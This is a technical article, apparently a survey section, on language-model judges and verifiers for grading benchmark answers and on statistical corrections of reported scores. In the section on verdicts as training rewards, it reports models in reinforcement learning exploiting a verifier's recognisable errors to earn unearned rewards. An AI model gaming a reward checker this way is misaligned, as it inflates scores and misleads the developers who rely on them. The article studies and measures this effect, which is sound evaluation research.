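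GPT-4 performed poorly partly because of the prompt. Verga and colleagues suspected that it was drawing on its own knowledge instead of just comparing the two answers. When they told it not to "overthink" and not to worry about whether the answers were true, its kappa on Natural Questions rose from 0.627 to 0.725, level with GPT-3.5. The same instructions made almost no difference to Claude 3 Haiku's performance and severely worsened GPT-3.5's, so a prompt tuned for one judge may be wrong for another.

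Panels do have one clear benefit, which is that their errors vary less from one system to another. On questions that require several steps of research, the panel's scoring errors had a standard deviation of 2.2 points across systems, against 6.1 for GPT-3.5. On one of the two datasets, each judge also overrated its own answers more than other models' answers. Using judges from different companies dilutes this bias, so a panel is most useful when a benchmark includes models related to the judge. Otherwise, an evaluator with a few hundred human marks can use them to find the best single judge and pay for only one call.

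### Sending doubtful cases to a larger model

A panel spends the same amount on every response. With escalation, a cheap judge marks everything, and only the verdicts it is unsure of go to a stronger judge. If a share e of the responses goes on to the second stage,

cost per response = cheap judge's fee + e × stronger judge's fee.

At the fees above, sending a fifth of GPT-4.1 mini's verdicts to GPT-6 Astra would cost $2.83 per 1,000 responses, less than a quarter of the cost of using GPT-6 Astra for every response.

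Sending a small model's least confident verdicts to a stronger judge helps more when the small model's confidence is a good guide to its mistakes. For example, a small model might make 100 errors in 1,000 verdicts and escalate the 200 it is least sure of. If those 200 contain 60 of the errors, and the stronger judge gets 10 of the 200 wrong, 50 errors remain. If the small model's confidence is unrelated to its accuracy, the 200 contain only about 20 of the errors, and about 90 remain.

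Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, showed how to set the confidence threshold so that accepted verdicts stay within a target rate of disagreement with people. The evaluator first collects human-labelled cases, 500 in the main experiments. Starting with a very high threshold, such as 0.999, the evaluator counts how often the judge disagrees with people on the cases above it and calculates an upper limit for the true disagreement rate. The evaluator then lowers the threshold step by step as long as that limit stays within the target.

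An evaluator might want to be 90% certain that a judge's confident verdicts agree with people's at least 90% of the time. In a sample of 100 such verdicts, five disagreements would be acceptable but six would be too many, even though 6% is below the 10% limit. A judge that disagrees with people 10% of the time would still produce six or fewer disagreements in about 12% of such samples.

The method also needs a usable measure of confidence. The probability a model assigned to its own label was far too high, especially for small models. Jung and colleagues replaced it with simulated annotators. They showed the judge a few labels from one person, asked for a verdict, repeated this with labels from other people and averaged the probabilities. On one dataset, this cut the average gap between Mistral 7B's confidence and its accuracy from 37 points to 7.5.

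Their experiments were about which of two chatbot replies people prefer, which is much more subjective than whether a short answer is right. The next table shows results with one simulated annotator per judge.

| Judges, in order of use | Target agreement | Agreement reached | Cases given a verdict | Cost (GPT-4 alone = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | None | 77.8% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | 80% | 80.2% | 77.6% | 0.22 |
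| Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | 85% | 85.2% | 60.9% | 0.66 |
| Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8x7B, GPT-3.5 | 80% | 80.3% | 68.3% | 0.13 |

The second column from the right shows the drawback. If even the last judge's confidence is too low, the case gets no verdict, and the guarantee covers only the rest. A benchmark score needs a verdict on every response, and dropping the doubtful ones would distort it because they tend to be the hard ones, so people would have to mark them. In the LoCoMo example, the 22.4% left over in the second row would be more than 10,000 responses, which would take about 170 hours to mark. Short answers should leave far fewer doubtful cases, but this has not yet been shown.

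Li, Miao and colleagues tested a simpler version on current models, with JEV as the cheap judge and GPT-6 Astra as the final one, so that every case got a verdict. They fixed the threshold in advance and applied it to 1,610 new pairs of responses, again asking which was better. JEV passed 31% of the pairs on to GPT-6 Astra. The combination was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 Astra alone, at 41% of the cost.

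The saving shrinks as the material gets harder. On two further sets of pairs, where JEV trailed GPT-6 Astra by 14 points, it had to escalate 74% of the cases. Accuracy then matched GPT-6 Astra's exactly, but the fee fell by only a quarter. JEV did well when it could judge directly from the text, coming within three points of GPT-6 Astra when it matched final answers to a reference. It fell 7 to 28 points behind on tasks that required reasoning, such as mathematics, code and logic puzzles. Most short-answer grading resembles the easier kind, which suggests that few cases would need escalating.

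Li, Miao and colleagues tried eight inexpensive or open models as the first-stage judge. Only JEV kept the combination within two points of GPT-6 Astra on both main benchmarks while saving at least 30% on each. Picking the threshold that looked best on about 100 labelled cases carried a 45% risk of losing more than two points of accuracy. A cautious rule based on a confidence limit, like the one in *Trust or Escalate*, reduced the risk to about 5%.

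Escalation cannot catch a mistake that the first judge makes confidently. JEV's confidence was less reliable when the worse response was more elaborately written, and a small judge with a lenient prompt might be just as confident when it accepts a vague answer about Melanie's pets. The sample that people mark should therefore include the first judge's confident verdicts as well as the cases it escalated.

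## Small models trained to check answers

Most of the judges discussed so far are general-purpose models that follow a prompt. Developers can also train a small model solely to check responses against reference answers. Such a model, called a verifier, learns most of its matching rules from thousands of labelled examples rather than from a prompt.

Developers usually make one in five steps:

1. They collect responses from many models on many benchmarks, so that the examples include terse answers, long explanations and answers that change halfway through.
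2. They label each response correct or wrong. Strong models do most of this work, and people mark the cases on which those models disagree.
3. They add hard cases, such as a right answer in an unusual format.
4. They fine-tune a small model, which means continuing its training on these examples until it returns the right label.
5. They test it on benchmarks that supplied none of the training examples.

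The test on new benchmarks matters because a verifier can do well on familiar material and badly elsewhere. Li and colleagues found an extreme case in 2024 while working on CFMatch. Bulian and colleagues' classifier, which was about 90% accurate on SQuAD answers, disagreed with the human marks on 702 of 1,688 responses (42%) from a dataset about causes and effects. It accepted "Wednesday" for "Thursday" and "more" for "less", words that appear in similar sentences but contradict each other.

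For CFMatch, Li and colleagues adapted rules from quiz competitions, whose judges have to settle disputes consistently. One rule concerns precision. If the reference answer to a question about the Eiffel Tower's location is "France", "Europe" is wrong. The researchers wrote five to ten examples for each rule and used GPT-4 to generate more, 4,234 in all. GPT-4's labels were least reliable for numbers, and it often treated "2008-2010" and "2010" as equivalent. The finished classifier combines word-overlap F1 with logistic regression, a simple statistical method, and takes up less than 1 MB. On a set of difficult quiz questions, it matched expert judgments more closely than the string metrics or a larger neural classifier did.

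### xVerify

CFMatch was meant for brief answers. Newer models often reason at length before they answer, so a verifier also has to find the final answer in a long text. In *xVerify*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a family of verifiers for this task. They collected 191,600 responses from 19 models on 24 datasets, with eight prompt styles, and selected about 47,500 for training and testing.

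GPT-4o labelled every selected response twice, with a different prompt each time. Eight annotators then spent three weeks marking the training responses on which the two labels differed, all the harder mathematics problems, and every response in the test sets. To add variety, the team renumbered multiple-choice options, rewrote formulas in equivalent forms and reworded the sentences that state the final answer. This brought the training set to 43,204 examples.

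They fine-tuned 14 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original weights unchanged. The table shows how often some of these verifiers matched the human labels. None of the training data came from the new datasets, and four of the models that answered the questions in those datasets were also new. CompassJudger-1 is a family of models trained as general-purpose judges.

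| Judge | Short answers, familiar datasets | Short answers, new datasets | All responses, familiar datasets | All responses, new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xVerify 0.5B | 97.49% | 97.00% | 96.85% | 95.53% |
| xVerify 7B | 97.32% | 97.49% | 97.50% | 96.37% |
| xVerify 32B | 97.06% | 97.35% | 97.40% | 96.60% |
| GPT-4o | 96.20% | 97.49% | 96.39% | 96.18% |
| CompassJudger-1 7B | 65.08% | 88.15% | 65.96% | 67.47% |
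| CompassJudger-1 32B | 96.11% | 96.86% | 91.69% | 92.04% |

On short answers, the smallest verifier was, for practical purposes, as good as the largest. It made seven more mistakes than GPT-4o on the 1,435 short answers from new datasets. Size helped more with mathematics, where the 0.5B verifier scored 91.9% on new datasets and the 32B verifier scored 95.6%.

The new datasets partly resembled the training data, since one of the two that supplied short answers was SimpleQA and the training set included a Chinese benchmark of the same type. Chen and colleagues also did not test the original models, so the table doesn't show how much the training helped. The low scores of CompassJudger-1 7B are a poor substitute for that comparison, because it was run with xVerify's prompt.

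A verifier also learns the matching rules its labellers used. The human annotators' guidelines required "strict string matching" for names, places and dates, whereas GPT-4o's prompts required only the same content and meaning. Taken literally, the annotators' rule would reject "7 May 2023" if the reference answer is "May 7th, 2023". The annotators may have applied the rule less strictly, but an evaluator who downloads the verifier cannot tell from its prompt, which has no rule for dates.

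### CompassVerifier and a harder test

A test is of little use for comparing judges when several of them score around 97%. For *CompassVerifier*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a harder test, VerifierBench, by discarding easy cases. They started with 1.32 million responses from more than 50 models, had three Qwen2.5 models judge each one, and dropped the responses on which all three agreed. DeepSeek-V3 then judged each response that was left with several prompts, and if its verdicts agreed, the response went into the training pool. People marked about 5,000 of the remaining cases, and 2,817 of these became the test.

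The training set combines 54,420 responses from the pool with two kinds of hard cases. DeepSeek-V3 wrote 18,118 examples in which a formula appears in different but equivalent forms. Another 24,294 examples target mistakes that judges often make, which the team identified by asking annotators to explain their labels. One such mistake is requiring every answer on a list when the question asks for any one of them.

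The next table gives accuracy on VerifierBench, both averaged over four subject areas and on its 354 short-text answers. The last column gives accuracy on the hard part of VerifyBench, a separate benchmark by another team. The Qwen models in the table are general-purpose and were not trained as verifiers.

| Judge | VerifierBench, average | VerifierBench, short text | VerifyBench, hard part |
|---|---|---|---|
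| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.9% | 65.0% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 73.3% | 76.6% | Not reported |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.1% | 81.6% | 81.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.1% | 83.1% | Not reported |
| xVerify 0.5B | 79.8% | 64.7% | 77.9% |
| xVerify 8B | 80.8% | 65.3% | 83.2% |
| CompassVerifier 3B | 85.0% | 78.8% | 87.4% |
| CompassVerifier 7B | 87.5% | 87.6% | 88.1% |
| CompassVerifier 32B | 90.8% | 88.4% | 89.7% |

These scores are a poor guide to accuracy on ordinary responses. VerifierBench contains only disputed responses, most of them wrong, and a judge that rejected everything would be right about 61% of the time. The selection particularly disadvantages the Qwen2.5 models and DeepSeek-V3, because their disagreements determined which responses were kept. By contrast, CompassVerifier was trained on responses that went through the same process. VerifyBench is therefore the fairer comparison, and there the 7B CompassVerifier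 still beat the Qwen2.5 model of the same size by almost 23 points.

Both xVerify models beat GPT-4.1 on multiple-choice questions, but on disputed short answers xVerify did no better than Qwen2.5-7B, which had not been trained to check answers. xVerify's 97% score on short answers therefore came largely from cases that most judges would get right.

Most of CompassVerifier's improvement came from the basic training set. Fine-tuning on that set alone brought the 7B model to 84.0% on VerifierBench, and adding the two kinds of hard cases raised the score by another 3.5 points.

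CompassVerifier can also return a third label, "invalid", for refusals, responses that break off or repeat themselves endlessly, and faulty questions. Going from two labels to three lowered the 7B version's accuracy from 87.5% to 85.8% and GPT-4.1's from 81.1% to 74.4%. A trained verifier may therefore help more when an evaluator wants to count refusals separately than when two labels are enough.

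Training can also make a verifier dependent on one prompt. When Liu and colleagues replaced the usual prompts with VerifyBench's own, xVerify could no longer follow the instructions at all. The 32B version of CompassVerifier, which they had trained on many rewordings of its prompt, lost only 2.9 points.

### Training on a few hundred human labels

Most teams cannot collect a million responses. *More Human, More Efficient* (Wang and Lee, April 2026) used 679 responses to 97 questions about the Singapore Prison Service. Seven small models answered each question, and experts scored every response twice on six criteria, such as accuracy, clarity and conciseness, from −2 to 2. Wang and Lee then fine-tuned a quantized version of Qwen3-1.7B, which stores each weight in 4 bits instead of the usual 16, so the weights need less than 1 GB of memory.

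They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but treats a gap between 1 and 2 as a smaller disagreement than one between −2 and 2. The fine-tuned model reached 0.58, compared with 0.25 for GPT-5 mini, the best of the GPT models they prompted.

Some of that lead may come from overlap between the training and test sets. Wang and Lee enlarged the dataset by rewording the prompts, shuffling their parts and hiding some of the words, and only then set aside a tenth of the examples for testing. Different versions of the same response could therefore end up in both sets. Without these extra versions, the fine-tuned model scored 0.43 to 0.44, still well above GPT-5 mini.

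The study's task also differed from judging short answers. People can reasonably disagree about whether a response deserves a 1 or a 2 for clarity, and a fine-tuned model can learn how a particular group of experts uses the scale. Whether a date matches a reference answer depends less on who is marking. The study is therefore better evidence that a few hundred labels can teach a small model a group's scoring conventions than that they would make it better at recognizing equivalent answers.

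### Fixed rules first, a small model second

Fixed rules such as exact match rarely accept a wrong response, so an evaluator can trust the rules when they accept a response and send only the rejected responses to a verifier. This saves money and prevents the verifier from rejecting a response that plainly matches the reference answer.

The method is most common in mathematics, where programs can recognize that 1/2 and 0.5 are equal. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three such programs on 8,000 responses that GPT-4o had labelled. Precision, the share of accepted responses that are right, was above 99%, but recall (another name for sensitivity) averaged only 86% and fell to 78% on the hardest dataset. The programs failed to match "3 hours" with "180 minutes", for example. Recall also fell as the answering models became stronger, because the stronger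 models solved problems with more complicated answers.

*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) found the same weakness on a larger scale. A 7-billion-parameter model answered more than 250,000 mathematics problems four times each, and a rule-based checker marked 226,000 of the responses wrong. About 87,000 of those (38.5%) were right. The most common cause of these errors was ordinary language in the response or the reference answer, followed by differences in formatting and notation. Xu and colleagues counted a response as right only if two other models accepted it, and a manual check of 200 such responses found one mistake.

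The 38.5% is the share of the checker's rejections that were right responses, not the share of all right responses that it rejected. There were about a million responses in total, so if the checker accepted nearly all the others, it rejected roughly one right response in ten.

Xu and colleagues fine-tuned TinyV, a verifier with 1.5 billion parameters, to recover these responses. They trained it on 159,000 examples, half right and half wrong. TinyV runs only when the rules reject a response, and it answers "True" or "False". They also trained a version that reasons first, but it was too slow for their purpose.

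The second stage gets the harder cases, so its accuracy on them matters more than its overall accuracy. Huang and colleagues measured this for several small models, using responses that the rules had not accepted, about 17% of which were correct. The published averages allow an estimate of how each model would judge 100 such responses, 17 correct and 83 wrong.

| Model in the second stage | Trained as a verifier | Precision | Recall | Right responses recovered | Wrong responses accepted |
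|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | No | 0.66 | 0.54 | 9 | 5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | No | 0.84 | 0.51 | 9 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | No | 0.79 | 0.59 | 10 | 3 |
| xVerify 0.5B | Yes | 0.79 | 0.62 | 11 | 3 |
| xVerify 3B | Yes | 0.90 | 0.78 | 13 | 1 |
| General-verifier 1.5B | Yes | 0.90 | 0.86 | 15 | 2 |

All six models correct more errors than they add. The smallest trained verifier does about as well as an untrained reasoning model 14 times its size, and the two larger trained verifiers do clearly better. When Huang and colleagues ran an untrained 1.5B reasoning model after the rule-based check, recall rose by about three points and precision stayed above 98%.

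On a short-answer benchmark, exact match against all listed reference answers can serve as the first stage. Substring match is riskier, because responses it wrongly accepts never reach the second stage.

The rules need as much documentation as a judge's prompt. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, October 2026), a review of 58 studies, cites an audit of mathematics checkers in four configurations. Each configuration marked the same rewritten reference answers, all mathematically identical to the originals. One configuration accepted 53.8% of them and another accepted 95.2%.

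### Verdicts as training rewards

Developers build many of these verifiers to train models as well as to test them. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several responses to the same question, a verifier gives each one a reward of 1 or 0, and training makes responses like the rewarded ones more likely. The verifier's mistakes therefore affect what the model learns.

False rejections waste training questions because the model learns nothing from comparing responses that all get the same reward. Early in one of Xu and colleagues' training runs, the rule-based checker found no right response for 50% of the questions, but only 35% actually had none. The other 15% were mostly hard questions that the model had just begun to solve.

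If a checker's errors are random, a right response earns an average reward equal to the checker's sensitivity, and a wrong one earns an average reward equal to its false acceptance rate. The model being rewarded learns from the difference between these two rates, which *Judging the Judges* calls Pc.

Gupta and Joshi quote error rates in both directions for two checkers on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems.

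| Checker | Wrong responses accepted | Right responses rejected | Difference in average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language model | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |

Because of its errors, the language model provides little more than half as much signal as the rules. Another model-based checker in the review was stricter. It accepted only 2.0% of wrong responses but rejected 39.2% of right ones, although the wrong responses in that test were artificial.

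Training can work despite many random errors in the rewards. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 72.0% on MATH-500 after training with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were right. But a Llama model of similar size collapsed when 30% were reversed.

The model in training can adapt to the checker's errors when they follow a pattern. If a checker rejects every date written in words, the model will learn to write dates in figures, which does no harm. But if the checker wrongly accepts some recognizable kind of response, the model may produce that kind more and more often, because it earns a reward each time. An error that is rare at first can then become common, and a test on a fixed set of responses will not reveal this.

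Huang and colleagues saw the effect when they fine-tuned a verifier of their own. Fine-tuning raised its precision from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62 on responses that the rules had rejected. They then trained a 7B model with each version of the verifier, using it to recheck answers that the rules rejected. The model averaged 57.3% on six mathematics benchmarks with the original verifier but 55.6% with the fine-tuned one, only slightly above the 55.0% it reached with rules alone. It had learned to exploit the fine-tuned verifier's errors, a problem that several other studies in Gupta and Joshi's review also report.

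Whether the verifier writes out its reasoning seems to matter here. Huang and colleagues' verifier did so before each verdict. When they repeated the training with xVerify 3B, which returns only a label, the average reward stayed within 0.004 of what GPT-4o would have given. Size may matter too, since the best reward in another experiment in the review was 0.704 with a 4B verifier and 0.871 with a 30B one.

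Small verifiers clearly helped in other training runs. Liu and colleagues trained a 4B model with different checkers and tested it on MATH-500. It scored 63.1% with fixed rules, 81.6% with Qwen2.5-32B, which had not been trained to check answers, and 82.2% with CompassVerifier 7B. Most of the gain came from replacing the rules with any capable model. Liu and colleagues had removed every problem with a whole-number answer, the kind that rules handle best, so the gap between rules and models would probably be smaller on an ordinary mix.

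Training with TinyV raised a 7B model's average score on four benchmarks from 51.8% to 54.5% and took only 6% more resources. Nearly all of that gain came from a benchmark of 250 questions that Xu and colleagues had chosen for having answers that are hard to check. Scores on the other three benchmarks rose or fell by about a point. Xu and colleagues graded those three with the rule-based checker, which may have rejected some right answers because they were in formats the model had learned to use while training with TinyV.

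A developer who trains a system against a verifier should have a different judge, or people, grade the final version. The system may have adapted to the first verifier's errors, which would make that verifier's scores too high.

### When to train a verifier and when to prompt a general model

Training helps most clearly when answers are hard to compare. On VerifierBench, CompassVerifier 7B was right on 85.1% of questions with several parts, compared with 68.3% for GPT-4.1, and on 77.0% of questions with numerical answers, compared with 64.1%. The gap was narrower on short text answers, at 87.6% and 83.1%, even though these were disputed cases. On more typical short answers from new datasets, xVerify and GPT-4o performed about equally well. Small models not trained to check answers can also do well on such answers. Chandak and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B agreed with a human marker almost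 as closely as another human did. The general models in these comparisons date from 2025 or earlier, so current cheap models may have narrowed the gap further.

Saving money is seldom a good reason to train a verifier for a single benchmark. In the earlier example of ten memory systems on LoCoMo, a verifier could save at most the $18 that GPT-4.1 mini would cost. A fast local verifier is worth much more in reinforcement learning, where training needs far more verdicts and has to wait for each batch of them. Xu and colleagues trained on 5,000 questions for 12 rounds with eight responses per question, which makes 480,000 verdicts in one run.

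A prompted model is the better choice when the matching rules are likely to change. An evaluator who decides that "May 2023" should no longer count as "7 May 2023" can add a sentence to the prompt, whereas a trained verifier may need new examples. The published verifiers learned from mathematics, multiple-choice and factual questions. Neither xVerify nor CompassVerifier was trained on examples from benchmarks of long conversations, where relative dates and vague answers cause many of the errors.

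Both verifiers are free to download, so an evaluator can test them and a prompted model on the same hand-marked sample and keep whichever agrees best with the human marks. If none is good enough and the marking rules are settled, fine-tuning on a few hundred more labels is a reasonable next step. All responses to a given question should then go in the same set, either training or test, so that the verifier cannot score well just by memorizing the question.

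## Correcting a reported score for judge errors

An evaluator who has measured a judge's rates of false acceptance and false rejection can use them to estimate the true accuracy from the raw score. The corrected score is usually less precise than the raw score appears to be, and a careless correction can make a comparison between systems worse.

### From the raw score to the true accuracy

Let t be the true accuracy (the share of responses that are right), p the raw score, s the judge's sensitivity and c its specificity. The judge accepts a share s of the right responses and a share 1 − c of the wrong ones, so

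p = st + (1 − c)(1 − t) = (s + c − 1)t + (1 − c).

Solving for t gives

t = (p + c − 1) / (s + c − 1).

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimate. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 as a way to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The invented judge in the first section has s = 0.95 and c = 0.80, so its raw score of 65% becomes

t = (0.65 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.45 / 0.75 = 60%.

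The quantity s + c − 1 is called Pc in *Judging the Judges* and Youden's J in statistics. Here it is 0.75, so each extra point of true accuracy adds 0.75 points to the raw score. If a system's true accuracy improves from 60% to 75%, its raw score rises from 65% to 76.25%, a gain of 11.25 points instead of 15.

| True accuracy | Raw score | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | +20 |
| 40% | 50% | +10 |
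| 60% | 65% | +5 |
| 80% | 80% | 0 |
| 90% | 87.5% | −2.5 |
| 100% | 95% | −5 |

The same judge flatters weak systems and underrates very strong ones. The error changes sign where false acceptances and false rejections cancel out, at

t = (1 − c) / (2 − s − c) = 0.20 / 0.25 = 80%.

Errors that cancel out on one set of data may not cancel out on another. In *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), the language model Zephyr labelled 43.0% of a set of tweets as hateful, the same share as in the human labels. But it missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and flagged 23.9% of the harmless ones. If only 10% of the tweets had been hateful, it would have flagged 28% of the set at the same error rates.

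### How precise a corrected score is

The calculation so far treats s and c as known, but they come from a limited number of human marks. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that allows for this. If people have marked m₁ right responses and m₀ wrong ones, and the judge has graded n further responses, the variance of the corrected score is approximately

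[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)²c(1 − c)/m₀ + t²s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s + c − 1)².

The terms in the square brackets reflect uncertainty about the raw score, the specificity and the sensitivity, in that order. A 95% interval extends 1.96 times the square root of the variance in each direction.

Suppose the invented judge's rates come from the 100 marked responses in the example (60 right and 40 wrong), and the judge then accepts 65% of 1,540 further responses. The terms are 0.000148, 0.000640 and 0.000285, and the corrected score is 60% with a margin of 8.6 points either way. The raw score would seem to have a margin of only 2.4 points. Most of the uncertainty comes from having just 40 wrong responses, so even an unlimited number of further verdicts from the judge would only cut the margin to 7.9 points.

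For small samples, Lee and colleagues add one imaginary correct verdict and one imaginary mistake to the counts behind s and c, and make a similar adjustment to the raw score. In the example, this gives an interval from 50% to 69%. In their simulations with 200 human labels and 1,000 judged responses, intervals calculated this way contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time. Intervals calculated from the raw score almost never contained it, except at a few values of the true accuracy.

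Lee and colleagues estimate that an interval less than 0.1 wide requires about 200 labels, half of them on right responses. Their example has s = 0.9, c = 0.7, a raw score of 0.3 and unlimited verdicts. This case is unusually favourable because the raw score equals the false acceptance rate, so the corrected accuracy is zero and the part of the interval below zero is cut off. Even so, their published formula gives a width of 0.13 for 200 labels, and about 360 labels are needed to reach 0.1. At a raw score of 0.7, the same judge would require about 540. The invented judge, which rejects wrong responses more reliably, would require about 230.

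Labels on right and wrong responses are not equally useful. Lee and colleagues find that the interval is shortest when, approximately,

m₀ / m₁ = (1/p − 1) × √((1 − c)/(1 − s)).

For the invented judge at a raw score of 65%, the ratio is 1.08, so the labels should be split almost equally. For a system that is right only 12% of the time, the raw score would be 29% and the ratio 4.9, so about five wrong responses should be labeled for each right one. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) likewise recommends that, when content is rare, most validation labels go to items outside the rare class. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with ten responses of each kind to estimate the error rates, then using those estimates to divide the remaining labels.

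Nobody knows which responses are right until someone has marked them. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* that the formulas leave out the work of finding right and wrong responses. If a system is right 90% of the time, people must mark about 400 responses to find 40 wrong ones.

Using the judge's verdicts to choose which responses people mark distorts the estimated error rates. If people marked 50 responses that the invented judge had accepted and 50 that it had rejected, its sensitivity would appear to be 0.91 instead of 0.95, and its specificity 0.88 instead of 0.80. To correct this, the evaluator would have to weight the counts by the original proportions of accepted and rejected responses. For this judge, even the ideal split between accepted and rejected responses needs only about 9% fewer labels than a random sample, so a random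 sample is usually the better choice.

When responses are related, the formula can make the interval too narrow. An alternative is the bootstrap, in which a program draws new samples from the data thousands of times, recalculates the result each time and reports the range containing 95% of the results. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used it to estimate how often different reviewers of a scientific paper made similar points. The program resampled whole papers, because pairs from the same paper are related, and also varied the judge's sensitivity (61/70) and specificity (91/94). On a short-answer benchmark, the equivalent is to resample whole questions. *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark of authoritarian leanings in language models, also resamples the human-labelled data together with the test items, and reports corrected rates by default wherever the models write open answers.

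### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) is the main alternative to the Rogan-Gladen correction. It does not estimate sensitivity or specificity. It takes the judge's average error on the labelled responses and subtracts it from the raw score:

estimate = p − (judge's score on the sample − human score on the sample).

In the example, the judge accepted 65 of the 100 labelled responses and people accepted 60, so PPI subtracts five percentage points. If the judge accepted 70% of the further responses, PPI would give 65%, while Rogan-Gladen would give 66.7%.

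A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human score and adjusts it by part of the difference between the judge's two scores:

estimate = human score on the sample + λ × (p − judge's score on the sample).

PPI++ chooses the weight λ to minimize the variance of the estimate, and λ is close to 0 if the judge's verdicts are a poor guide to which responses are right. In the example, λ is about 0.74, which gives 60 + 0.74 × 5 = 63.7%. PPI++ counts only part of the difference because the judge's higher score on the further responses is only partial evidence that more of them are right.

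The next table compares the methods for the invented judge, when the true accuracy is 60% and people mark a random sample.

| Method | Margin with 100 labels and 1,540 further verdicts | Labels for a 5-point margin, with unlimited verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Human marks alone | ±9.6 points | 369 |
| Rogan-Gladen | ±8.6 points | 253 |
| PPI | ±6.9 points | 165 |
| PPI++ | ±6.4 points | 150 |

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that in large samples PPI has a lower variance than Rogan-Gladen unless the judge is perfect, and that no standard method beats PPI++ with binary labels. PPI's advantage over Rogan-Gladen is greatest with poor judges, because Rogan-Gladen divides by s + c − 1, which is then small. When s and c were both 0.6 in their simulations, Rogan-Gladen's intervals were about ten times as wide as those of PPI++.

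They also tested the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two chatbot replies, with GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. With 41 to 49 human labels, the 90% intervals were 0.27 to 0.30 wide for PPI++ and 0.76 to 0.96 wide for Rogan-Gladen. The human labels alone would have given a width of about 0.25. The judges predicted people's preferences so poorly (s + c − 1 was between 0.14 and 0.46) that the main benefit of PPI++ was that it didn't make the intervals much wider.

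Choi and colleagues tested when using a judge with the Rogan-Gladen correction reduces the number of human labels needed. They had eight models judge one another's answers to the multiple-choice questions in MMLU-Pro. Only six of the 56 pairings of judge and tested model needed fewer labels than human marking alone, even with an ideal split and unlimited verdicts. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, but correcting GPT-5.5's score would still have taken four times as many labels as direct marking. These judges did not see the right answers, so a judge with a reference answer should do better.

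With PPI++, the gain depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human marks. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives the number of human labels that the combined data are worth:

effective labels = m / (1 − ρ²(1 − m/N)),

where m is the number of labelled responses and N the total number. For binary labels, ρ² is t(1 − t)(s + c − 1)² / (p(1 − p)), or 0.59 for the invented judge. A hundred labels in a benchmark of 1,540 responses are then worth about 225. In Arawjo's simulations, a judge brought a useful gain once ρ² reached about 0.4, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.6. Below 0.2 it was not worth using.

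### One labelled sample for several systems

Labelling a separate sample for every system is expensive, and Rogan-Gladen seems to make it unnecessary. Suppose people have labelled responses from a system that is right 60% of the time, and the invented judge then grades a second system that is right 30% of the time. The raw score is 42.5%. PPI subtracts the five-point overestimate measured on the first system and gives 37.5%, which is still too high. Rogan-Gladen gives exactly 30%, because s and c do not depend on how many responses are right. Lee and colleagues confirmed this advantage in simulations.

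A correction borrowed from another system holds only if the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on both systems. If the weaker system also gives vaguer wrong answers, a lenient judge will accept more of them. For example, if the judge rejects 80% of the labelled system's wrong answers (c = 0.80) but only 60% of those from a second system that is right 60% of the time, the second system's raw score is 73%. The borrowed correction lowers that to 70.7%, which removes only 2.3 of the 13 points of error.

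Sharing error rates also has a drawback that follows directly from the formula. When two systems share s and c, the term 1 − c cancels out of the comparison, leaving

corrected gap = raw gap / (s + c − 1).

Applying the same correction to both systems widens the gap between their scores but can never change which system is ahead. If the judge has put the wrong system first, the correction increases that system's lead.

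Fiedler (2026) shows this in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* with Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on the biology questions in MMLU-Pro. The judge, Mistral Large, saw each model's reasoning but neither its final answer nor a reference answer. It accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct responses but only 74.6% of Gemma's. The estimates below are bootstrap medians, so the leads can differ slightly from the gaps between the columns.

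| Estimate | Gemma | Qwen | Gemma's lead (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 76.6% | 71.8% | +4.8 |
| Raw score | 69.9% | 82.6% | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan-Gladen, Qwen's labels for both | 24.4% | 57.7% | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate labels | 57.5% | 57.7% | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, separate labels | 80.7% | 65.8% | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

For Qwen, s + c − 1 was 0.38, so the shared correction multiplied a misleading gap by 2.6. Separate labels removed that error, but the Rogan-Gladen interval was then too wide to be useful. PPI++ put the right model ahead using no more labels in total than the shared correction, but it overstated the lead and its interval did not contain the true value.

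Fiedler recommends measuring s + c − 1 for each system and checking whether the values differ. A large difference is a clear sign that a shared correction may mislead, but the correction can also mislead when the difference is small. On the mathematics questions, the interval for the difference in s + c − 1 included zero and Gemma was actually 0.3 points ahead, but the shared correction put it 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

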